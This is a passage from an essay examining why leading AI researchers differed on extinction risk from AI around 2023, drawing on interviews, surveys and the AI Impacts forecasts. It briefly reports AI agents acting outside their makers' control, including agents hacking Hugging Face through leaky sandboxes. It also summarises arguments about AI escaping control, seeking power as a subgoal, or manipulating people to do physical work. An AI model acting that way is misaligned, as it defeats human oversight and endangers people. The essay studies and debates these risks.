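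If Krueger was right, Bengio was somewhat more open to the problem in private than his interview suggested, and his views had begun to shift years before ChatGPT. But Krueger wanted Bengio to take the risk seriously and may have mistaken politeness for agreement. Going from dismissing a question to finding it reasonable is also a much smaller shift than the one Bengio described in 2023.

In November 2018 Bengio gave MIT Technology Review another interview, and Slashdot excerpted it under the headline *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried*. In the excerpt, he was concerned about competition between countries. He disliked the idea of an AI race and wanted scientists to think about how to use AI for the well-being of as many people as possible. He raised similar concerns about power and politics when he signed the pause letter in 2023.

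Bengio's later account of this period mostly agrees with the record. He recalls that after reading Russell's book he thought existential concerns were "worthy of attention" but would matter only in a distant future, and that he was glad some people studied AI safety. The LessWrong contributor had described him similarly in 2016. Bengio also writes that it "never even crossed my mind" to question whether some knowledge could be dangerous. This is harder to believe, since he had been discussing AI risk with his student, though he may have meant only publishing research and code.

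### How silence can break suddenly

Hinton and Bengio might still have been more worried than they said publicly. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had disliked their governments for years but hidden it, so nobody knew how many others felt the same.

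Suppose ten AI researchers are privately worried but afraid of looking foolish. The first will speak if one other person already has, the second if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who is waiting for ten. At first, nobody speaks. Then an eminent colleague retires and says publicly that he is worried. That is enough for the first researcher to speak, which is enough for the second, and soon all eleven have warned the public, although none of them has changed their mind about AI.

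A small change in one researcher's willingness to speak could have greatly reduced the number who did. If the second researcher had been waiting for three people to speak instead of two, only the eminent colleague and the first researcher would have spoken. A newspaper would have reported two worried scientists where it might have reported eleven, even though private opinion was the same.

An informational cascade can produce the same run of public statements, but in a cascade the later speakers come to believe what the earlier ones say, whereas in Kuran's account they believed it already. If preference falsification explains 2023, many researchers asked privately before that year should have said they were worried. They should also have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them and faced some penalty for speaking publicly.

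There is reasonable evidence that speaking publicly about AI risk carried a penalty. According to The New Yorker, researchers in 2015 who were neither doomsayers nor utopians found it hard to take a public position on AI's long-term dangers, partly because the debate over Bostrom's book was so polarised. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in 2023 that Krueger, by then an assistant professor at Cambridge who had helped to promote the extinction statement, used to be mocked for his concerns. Krueger said that scientists hesitated to speak because they didn't want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

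Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The way his organisation recruited signatories fits Kuran's theory. According to Roose, it showed its statement to a few famous experts, including Hinton, before the statement reached the major AI companies, where employees signed it. An employee who might not have wanted to sign first could see that Hinton was involved.

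But Hendrycks and Krueger both wanted people to think that many scientists shared their fears. We also can't tell from the mockery of one researcher how many others kept quiet because of it. Two studies from the first half of 2022 are more useful, because researchers gave their opinions confidentially before ChatGPT existed.

### What researchers said in confidence in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom, 92 of them selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates (2022) explains in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* that the first email did not mention the risks of advanced AI, so that people who cared about the subject would not be more likely to reply. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked the researchers what excited and worried them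 about AI and when they expected machines that could do a chief executive's job, then discussed the main arguments for existential risk with them.

Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that such machines would arrive eventually, and about a third of those mentioned a date within 50 years. Gates also presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Fifty-five people accepted the argument at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 must have done both. The 55 acceptances may therefore overstate how much hidden concern there was.

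Preference falsification requires people to have a private opinion to hide, and many of these researchers seem to have been forming one during the interviews. Thirty of the 55 who accepted the argument had not previously heard of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. When Gates followed up five or six months later, before ChatGPT came out and the publicity began, 51 per cent of the researchers said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

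The interviews probably overstate how receptive the field was. Gates says that the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample. The interviewer also argued back, and some people may have agreed out of politeness. The median age was about 30, so we can't infer much about what men of Hinton's generation were keeping to themselves. But the researchers were speaking privately, which made it easier to be candid. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, 83 of them later let Gates share their transcripts anonymously.

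A survey a few months later tested more directly whether researchers misjudged one another. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) questioned people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

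This design can show when a view is more or less common than people suppose. Respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues believed that larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17 per cent did. They judged their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-like abilities, fairly accurately. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that the subject should be a significant priority for researchers, and the guesses were similarly divided. If there had been a large silent majority, the guesses should have been well below the true figure.

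Thirty-six per cent of those who took a side also said it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Hendrycks was therefore right that more than a handful of people were worried before 2023. But "plausible" is a weak word, and the question would cover a military system that launched missiles by mistake as well as an AI that escaped human control.

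Researchers can also keep quiet about a danger because they have barely thought about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to want some of the same things, such as power or their own survival. The causation could run either way, since worried people have more reason to read about the problem. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and the sample included safety researchers from the fellowship that hosted the study. Still, the survey suggests that stigma can't explain all of the silence, since many researchers probably had no strong fear to express.

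Preference falsification therefore seems to explain part of what happened in 2023. Some people, like Krueger, had been worried for years and found it easier to say so once Hinton and Bengio had spoken. Many others were undecided or hadn't considered the question, and the events of that spring could have changed what they believed as well as what they said.

### What a signature meant

People can also sign a warning that they don't fully believe. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), investigated why people had signed the pause letter. They emailed 143 early signatories, including the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed.

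Almost none of the contributors had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

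The signatories backed the letter because they thought it would be useful. All of them felt companies were developing AI too fast, and many wanted to alert the public or push governments to act. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Others hoped the letter would make it easier for companies to slow down. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious".

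About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted replied, and those with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so we can't use the replies to estimate what share of all signatories disagreed with the letter. But the study shows that a serious scientist could sign it while rejecting most of it. Such signatures make the field look more alarmed than it is, just as silence from worried researchers makes it look calmer.

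It is also unsafe to infer that researchers who didn't sign the pause letter were unworried. Hinton did not sign it, although he was already worried. He told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause, because China would not stop even if the West did. Anyone who used the list of signatories to tell whether Hinton or Vardi feared extinction would have wrongly picked Vardi, who signed.

The extinction statement is better evidence of what its signatories believed, because it is only one sentence long and so gave them less to disagree with. Even so, a signatory might have thought that extinction was very unlikely but that the risk deserved more attention than it was getting.

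### How far to trust their explanations

Even sincere people can be wrong about why they believe something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

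In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. When asked why, they said it was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by working out a sensible reason, much as an outsider would, and mistake it for a memory of the actual cause.

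A researcher who had heard about ChatGPT all winter could make the same mistake, sincerely attributing his alarm to the quality of its reasoning when the constant discussion had caused much of it. Bengio's explanation, that a surprisingly good machine persuaded him, is what an outsider would guess. LeCun would be no better able to explain why he stayed calm.

But choosing stockings takes little thought, whereas Bengio spent months on the question. People can often report the steps of an argument they worked through consciously, even if they can't tell why they found it convincing that month and not a year earlier. Bengio's account also includes some things he did, such as looking for ChatGPT's failures at first, and actions are easier to remember accurately than causes.

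Statements from the time can't reveal causes directly either, but they can show what changed and when, including the reasons people gave. In 2015 Hinton said he did his research because discovery was too sweet to resist. In 2023 he told Lazarus that doing it had been "a wise decision at the time", because the benefits had looked great and certain while the risks were distant and uncertain. Both reasons may be true, and the first may have been partly a joke. But the later reason is more respectable, and in 2015 he had passed over "the usual arguments" to give the earlier one.

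In Hinton's case, the record supports a real change of belief, though a narrower one than he remembers. He already thought people would probably fail to control a more intelligent machine, and he had said so in front of a journalist. In 2023 he came to think he might live to see such a machine. This fits his explanation that language models and his work on analog chips changed his view of digital intelligence, because those reasons mainly concern how soon such machines might arrive. It counts against the idea that he had long been hiding his fears, or that he picked up the argument about control during the excitement of that spring.

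Private conversations may still have influenced Hinton's timeline. He told Lazarus that he talked regularly to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and OpenAI's chief scientist, who was "quite concerned". Sutskever knew more than almost anyone about what OpenAI's next systems could do, so if he influenced Hinton, it may have been by sharing evidence, by showing his own concern, or both.

Bengio's beliefs changed more than Hinton's, and the best evidence is what he wrote while they were changing. When he explained why he had signed the pause letter, he pointed to political manipulation, and he stressed loss of control only later. If he had been hiding a fear of extinction, he could have revealed it then, since he had already taken much of the risk of speaking out. The simpler explanation is that he was becoming more worried, though he may have been revealing an old fear in stages as it became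 safer to do so. He had taken the danger seriously since at least 2019, and perhaps since his conversations with Krueger, but it became urgent for him only in 2023, after he had begun to speak publicly.

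## Why other leading researchers saw the same systems and were not persuaded

By the spring of 2023 any AI researcher could try ChatGPT and GPT-4, but many of the most eminent were not alarmed. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and some of Bengio's own colleagues in Montreal rejected the idea that AI was a serious threat to human survival.

If two people see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, the evidence alone can't explain why they differ. GPT-4 may have caused Bengio to turn to AI risk, but a full explanation must also account for why LeCun didn't respond the same way.

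### LeCun's two reasons

LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to control the systems that eventually do.

He repeated the first claim at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, on 16 September 2026. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports him as saying that language models have very limited abilities and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun believes that an intelligent machine also needs a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that lets it predict what will happen. A program that has read thousands of recipes might explain how to carry a full pan of soup but fail to foresee that a particular pan is about to spill. On this view, a chatbot that writes better is not much closer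 to human intelligence. LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is an attempt to build systems that learn world models.

In a 2024 interview on the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, LeCun explained why he expected humans to keep control of AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his argument premise by premise. He said superintelligence would not arrive in a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Engineers would first build something as smart as a cat, and would add safeguards as they built smarter systems. He compared this to the turbojet, which became safer as engineers improved it over decades, without anyone first discovering a general principle of safety.

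He also argued that people could use well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones, since many groups would be building AI at once. He did not expect AI to want power. The desire to dominate is part of the nature of social species, he argued, but engineers have little reason to build it into machines and good reason to make them submissive.

This is a serious argument, because most technologies have become safer through trial and error. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who according to Field puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, objects that people may not get a second trial. Engineers can study a failed turbojet and improve the next one, but nobody could do that after human extinction. LeCun, who puts the chance below 1 per cent, can reply that if progress is gradual, the early failures will be small enough to learn from. The disagreement therefore depends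 largely on whether a dangerous system would cause minor accidents before a catastrophic one.

Hinton's argument about subgoals also avoids LeCun's point about domination, because it doesn't assume that machines want power for its own sake. LeCun answers that engineers can give AI explicit rules such as "obey humans". But he said this of the "objective-driven" systems he hopes to build, and told Fridman that language models can't be controlled in the same way. If language models did lead to human-level AI, contrary to his expectation, that difference would be a reason for concern.

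### Ng and the missing mechanism

Ng's *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, came out the week after the extinction statement. He wrote that he greatly respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He acknowledged other risks, including bias, job losses and concentrated power, and weighed them against AI's benefits in medicine, road safety and education.

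Ng wanted the people who predicted extinction to explain how it would happen, though he did not try to prove it impossible. That is a reasonable request of anyone who makes an extraordinary claim. He also endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies predictably set off moral panics. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. If most such fears prove baseless, there is some reason to doubt a new one.

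However, the examples came from a website that collects mistaken fears, and one that collected early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol would give the opposite impression. Ng himself noted that this time prominent scientists in the field shared the fear. His difficulty in imagining a mechanism is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster even though he usually can't see how it will happen.

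Ng also discussed the risk publicly with Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine, both men stressed that researchers needed to reach a consensus. They did not reach one themselves. In June 2023 Ng had said that he didn't understand the case for alarm, and by October he was attributing some of the alarm to commercial motives. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him that month as saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Hearing the argument from Hinton himself had evidently not persuaded him.

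### Sceptics at Bengio's institute

Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar responded to the extinction statement with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. According to the magazine's credits, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar belong to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

Some of the researchers who were not persuaded accept that a superintelligent AI could conceivably wipe out humanity, but think it extremely unlikely. One species generally causes another's extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They argue that even if somebody built a superintelligent AI, it would not compete with people for resources, because people would supply its electricity, chips and networks. To manage without them, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power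 stations and factories. Until then, they argue, it would have as much reason to preserve humanity as humanity has to preserve the plants that produce its oxygen.

Full automation would take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software. Richards and colleagues call the major steps along the way checkpoints, at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. They make a similar argument about weapons. An AI in control of nuclear or biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people, but so could a stupid one, and governments should refuse to build such a system however intelligent it is.

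Their essay is more useful than Ng's letter because it names developments that would make them more worried. It also answers Hinton's point that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than a plant. Superior intelligence therefore does not decide which species survive. But the plants did this without hostility or a plan, so the example also suggests that an AI could destroy people as a side effect.

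Checkpoints protect people only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. Companies automate mines and factories because it saves money, so each step could look like ordinary progress. An AI might also persuade people to do its physical work. Richards and colleagues consider this possibility and recommend public education and anti-manipulation software, like existing defences against fraudulent emails. Such measures should help against present systems, but we can't assume they would work against a system far more persuasive than any person.

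The essay's other main argument is about how much priority extinction risk should get. Pascal argued that one should believe in God because hell, however improbable, would be infinitely bad. Richards and colleagues think that worry about extinction often follows the same reasoning, since an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. People don't live by this reasoning, and they spend little on deflecting asteroids even though an asteroid could kill everyone. Regulators also have limited time, and a rule aimed at rogue AI may do harm elsewhere. Restricting the open release of models, for instance, might make it harder to prevent monopolies.

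That is a good reply to someone who thinks extinction is very improbable but wants to prioritise it anyway. It doesn't answer someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, because a risk that large would deserve attention without any appeal to infinity. So people disagree about priority largely because they disagree about probability.

The three Mila researchers also complicate the idea that alarm spread through personal contact. They belonged to the institute of Bengio, one of the world's most worried AI researchers, and publicly disagreed with a statement he had signed. Three people are too few to show how many of his other colleagues he influenced. But if a respected colleague's alarm were usually enough to turn researchers to AI risk, we would expect it to have affected these three more.

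### One chatbot, two likelihood ratios

The best rational explanation of these disagreements is that the researchers had different views of intelligence and control before they saw the new systems. The same observation can then be strong evidence to one person and weak evidence to another, even if both reason correctly.

Suppose Maya and Tom each put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. They then watch a chatbot solve some unfamiliar reasoning problems. Maya has always thought reasoning was the main thing machines lacked, so she would have given this performance an 80 per cent chance if human-level AI is near, but only 10 per cent if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds rise to 8 to 9, or a probability of 47 per cent.

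Tom thinks the hard part is understanding the physical world, and that a machine could learn to solve verbal problems just by reading enough. He would have given the performance a 60 per cent chance if human-level AI is near and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. His likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.2, which raises his credence that human-level AI is near to about 12 per cent.

Their views about control then widen the gap. If Maya thinks human-level AI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, her estimate of the 20-year risk rises from 2 per cent to 9.4 per cent. If Tom puts that chance at 1 per cent, his rises from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Maya now thinks the risk is 80 times as great as Tom does, although they started with the same timeline and watched the same chatbot. (All these numbers are invented.)

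Bengio resembles Maya because he had said in advance that neural networks lacked deliberate reasoning. LeCun resembles Tom, although not perfectly. If Bengio's Senate testimony is right, LeCun also shortened his timeline considerably, so his calm must depend heavily on his confidence that people will stay in control of AI.

This explanation doesn't tell us why Maya and Tom had different theories in the first place. Tom's small likelihood ratio could also be hindsight, if he decided only after seeing the chatbot that he would have expected it all along. He would be more credible if he said in advance what a language model would have to do to change his mind. Maya should do the same, since a worried person can also interpret every new system as confirmation.

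### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues provide some evidence that disagreements about AI risk have this structure. They used language models to analyse 491 episodes of Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

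The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40 per cent of these were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and 26 per cent were about forecasts, such as how gradually AI will improve. Both shares were well above what one would expect from how often speakers used such premises. Disagreements about present or past facts made up 19 per cent, about half the expected share, and disagreements about values made up 11 per cent.

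LeCun and Yampolskiy are typical of researchers who disagree about AI risk. Both think extinction would be terrible, and they largely agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a serious failure. We would expect this if they had interpreted the same evidence with different theories.

There are reasons for caution. Fridman chose the guests, who include investors and company executives as well as scientists. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this tested how well the models had extracted arguments from summaries, not how well they had classified the disagreements.

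More importantly, Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said and make no claim about why they said it. A guest who secretly fears for his company's share price will still talk about causes and forecasts, because people give such reasons when they argue about risk. His belief about causes may also be sincere but influenced by his employer or friends. The study therefore shows that the two sides have a real intellectual disagreement, but it can't explain how it arose.

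### Learning or self-selection

Perhaps some sceptics hadn't heard the arguments for concern. Field suggests this about his least concerned respondents, who were also the least familiar with AI safety. He asked respondents how well they knew the idea of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

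Learning could explain why respondents who were more familiar with safety ideas were also more worried. A researcher who studies the problem may discover that an off switch is a less reliable defence than it sounds. But self-selection would produce the same correlation if people who find the subject silly don't read about it. Self-selection could also have affected who answered the survey. The response rate was low, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. About one respondent in eleven worked on AI safety, and these people may account for some of the correlation because they were both familiar with the ideas and concerned by profession.

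The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was also modest, at −0.23. This means that about 5 per cent of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other (the square of −0.23).

Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts: a short passage by Stuart Russell, either of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish that the readings had any effect. This is weak evidence against the learning explanation, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per group, and nobody can learn a field from a five-minute passage. After Gates's longer interviews, half the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, which suggests that learning sometimes matters.

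Sceptics could equally claim that alarm comes from ignorance of engineering, since Field found that his most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. But ignorance does not explain the disagreement among the leading figures. Hinton and Bengio know how neural networks work, and LeCun and the researchers who wrote in Noema know the arguments for concern well enough to answer them.

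### What the sceptics stood to gain

The symmetry principle means that anyone who examines Hinton's and Bengio's incentives must also examine the sceptics'. LeCun worked for Meta, which let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Meta therefore had a commercial interest in avoiding strict rules on releasing models, and fear of extinction makes such rules more likely. Ng had founded several AI startups in Silicon Valley, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *AI researcher, Stanford professor Andrew Ng* (2023). He accused large companies of using fear to hold back their competitors, but founders of small companies also gain if governments avoid rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

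Where someone works is a poor guide to what they think about the risk of extinction from AI. Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in Noema that it should not be a global priority, while the head of Google DeepMind signed the statement saying that it should. Some sceptics don't work for AI companies. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is an emeritus professor at Berkeley and now works at Inria, a French national research institute. In an interview with Libération, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said it is very harmful for such talk to dominate public discussion (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

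Jordan has a reputation to protect even without a company. He had warned as early as 2019 that the term "artificial intelligence" was misleading, and he told Cerf it was obvious the term would create "the hysteria we're seeing now". He blames much of the present alarm on naive 25-year-olds at AI companies who have never built real products and who know that a dramatic resignation will attract attention. Even if he is right, this can't explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, since they were neither young nor inexperienced.

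Across all the AI topics on Fridman's podcast, Koçak and colleagues found that speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than others. Their jobs may make them more hopeful or more guarded. But people who think a technology is dangerous may also avoid jobs in that industry, or leave them as Hinton did, which would produce the same difference even if the jobs had no effect on them.

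### LeCun after Meta

LeCun has since left Meta too, after 12 years there, so we can see whether his opinion depended on working for the company. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). If he had played down the danger mainly to please his employer, we would expect him to become more worried, or at least quieter, once he was free to speak.

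LeCun did neither. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Forlini asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their makers' control, such as the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July. LeCun said that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were totally preventable. A worried researcher could agree with all of this and still find it alarming that a leading company had failed to prevent one.

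On 12 October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, Park's (2026) report for a Korean news site. He repeated the arguments he had given Fridman while at Meta, that AI would improve gradually and that building it was like building jets. But he also said that current AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception for a sceptic to make, since people use both to build AI.

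LeCun's consistency counts against a simple explanation by employer, and so does his low opinion of language models, which Meta was developing. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) reports that a reorganisation had given him a new boss before he left. But his departure only partly tests that explanation, because Meta remained a partner of his new venture, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He had also defended his position in public for years, so abandoning it would be embarrassing whoever paid him.

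His research programme is a more plausible social influence than his salary. His new company, AMI Labs, exists to develop the kind of AI that he thinks will succeed where language models fail. If language models reached human-level intelligence first, the company and years of his own research would lose much of their purpose. But Channels TV (2025) quotes him as saying that he had already pursued this programme for several years at Meta. He probably founded the company because he believed in the idea, even if owning the company now makes the idea harder to give up.

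LeCun is much less willing to look for reasons behind his opponents' beliefs. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "completely deluded". In November, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers to get governments to ban open models and to stay in control himself. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because if Amodei is deluded, he believes his warnings and isn't exaggerating them on purpose. Neither accusation explains why Hinton, who runs no AI company, is afraid.

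Bengio also offers a psychological explanation of his opponents' views, though more gently. In an interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that some people were still "in denial" about how far AI had come, and he again criticized his own past in similar terms. Denial may explain why some researchers never considered the danger, but it explains LeCun's position less well, since he has discussed the danger publicly for years and gives reasons for disagreeing.

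## What surveys of machine learning researchers show for the same period

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are three of many thousands of researchers in the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed large numbers of the others on the future of AI since 2016. It ran one survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and another in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. Between the two surveys, researchers' forecasts for human-level AI became 13 years earlier, but their estimates of the danger hardly changed.

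### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts emails its survey to people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and almost four times as many people took part as in 2022.

The main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible. HLMI means machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge whether such machines are feasible, even if nobody would use them, and ignore work such as jury service in which being human matters for its own sake. Half of them name the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible in a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and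 50. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The 50 per cent date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

The surveys also include two kinds of question about catastrophe. The general question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the wording that Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience. It has no deadline and doesn't assume that HLMI will ever exist. For the outcomes question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100 per cent among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (the example given is extinction).

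The most recent round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. The table's figures for that round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | General question, median | General question, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | not asked | not asked |
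| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

(AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 date as 2059, and small changes to its code and data later made it 2060.)

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome from AI. The median was still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023.

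### Earlier dates, the same danger

Between 2016 and 2022 the 50 per cent date moved by only one year, although GPT-3 came out in that time. Bengio's views also changed little after GPT-3. The date then moved by 13 years in little more than a year. The rational explanation predicts a shift like this if researchers learned something about timing from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that they had not learned from earlier systems.

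The steady risk estimates are consistent with this, because the general question has no deadline. A researcher who now expects HLMI in 2047 instead of 2060 should raise her estimate of the risk within the next 20 years, but she can still answer 5 per cent to a question about all future advances.

The typical researcher's answers changed in much the same way as Hinton's statements had since 2015. Both came to expect human-level AI sooner, while their opinions of the danger stayed roughly the same. But Hinton's opinion was already much bleaker than the typical researcher's, so the earlier date gave him much more to worry about.

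By October 2023, researchers' median estimate of the risk on the general question hadn't changed, and the mean had risen by half a percentage point. The mean on the outcomes question had fallen by more than a third. These answers are hard to reconcile with a strong media effect on the whole field, because estimates should have risen if the year's publicity had frightened researchers.

Some of the field's concern also predates the publicity. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found that 68 per cent wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47 per cent in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 72 per cent wanted more safety research. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come before ChatGPT. However, the samples differed, and the 2021 paper defined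 safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust, which researchers could support for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Excitement could still have affected the dates. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these questions had appeared in 2022. On average, researchers expected these 32 tasks only one year earlier than before, and they expected 11 of them later. If they had learned a lot about the pace of AI, it is a little surprising that their forecasts for HLMI changed so much more than their forecasts for tasks they could picture clearly. The general mood may affect answers more when the question is vague.

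But the difference has a reasonable explanation. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. Language models also impressed people largely because one system could do so many different things, which is better evidence about machines that can do everything than about a single task such as folding shirts.

### How much the comparison can bear

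AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so a change in the average doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If the extra conferences brought in many more of them, that alone would have moved the date. But it can't explain much of the 13-year shift, because even a 30-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would have moved the average by only about three years (0.3 × 11). Grace and colleagues also found that adding the new venues had no notable effect on opinion. A change of sample could more easily have hidden a small rise in the risk estimates.

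The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who were asked for a number of years gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds almost the same as every task, but the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for every task. These differences make 2047 too uncertain to plan around. The shift toward earlier dates is more trustworthy, because the date for occupations also moved up, from 2164 to 2116, and even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

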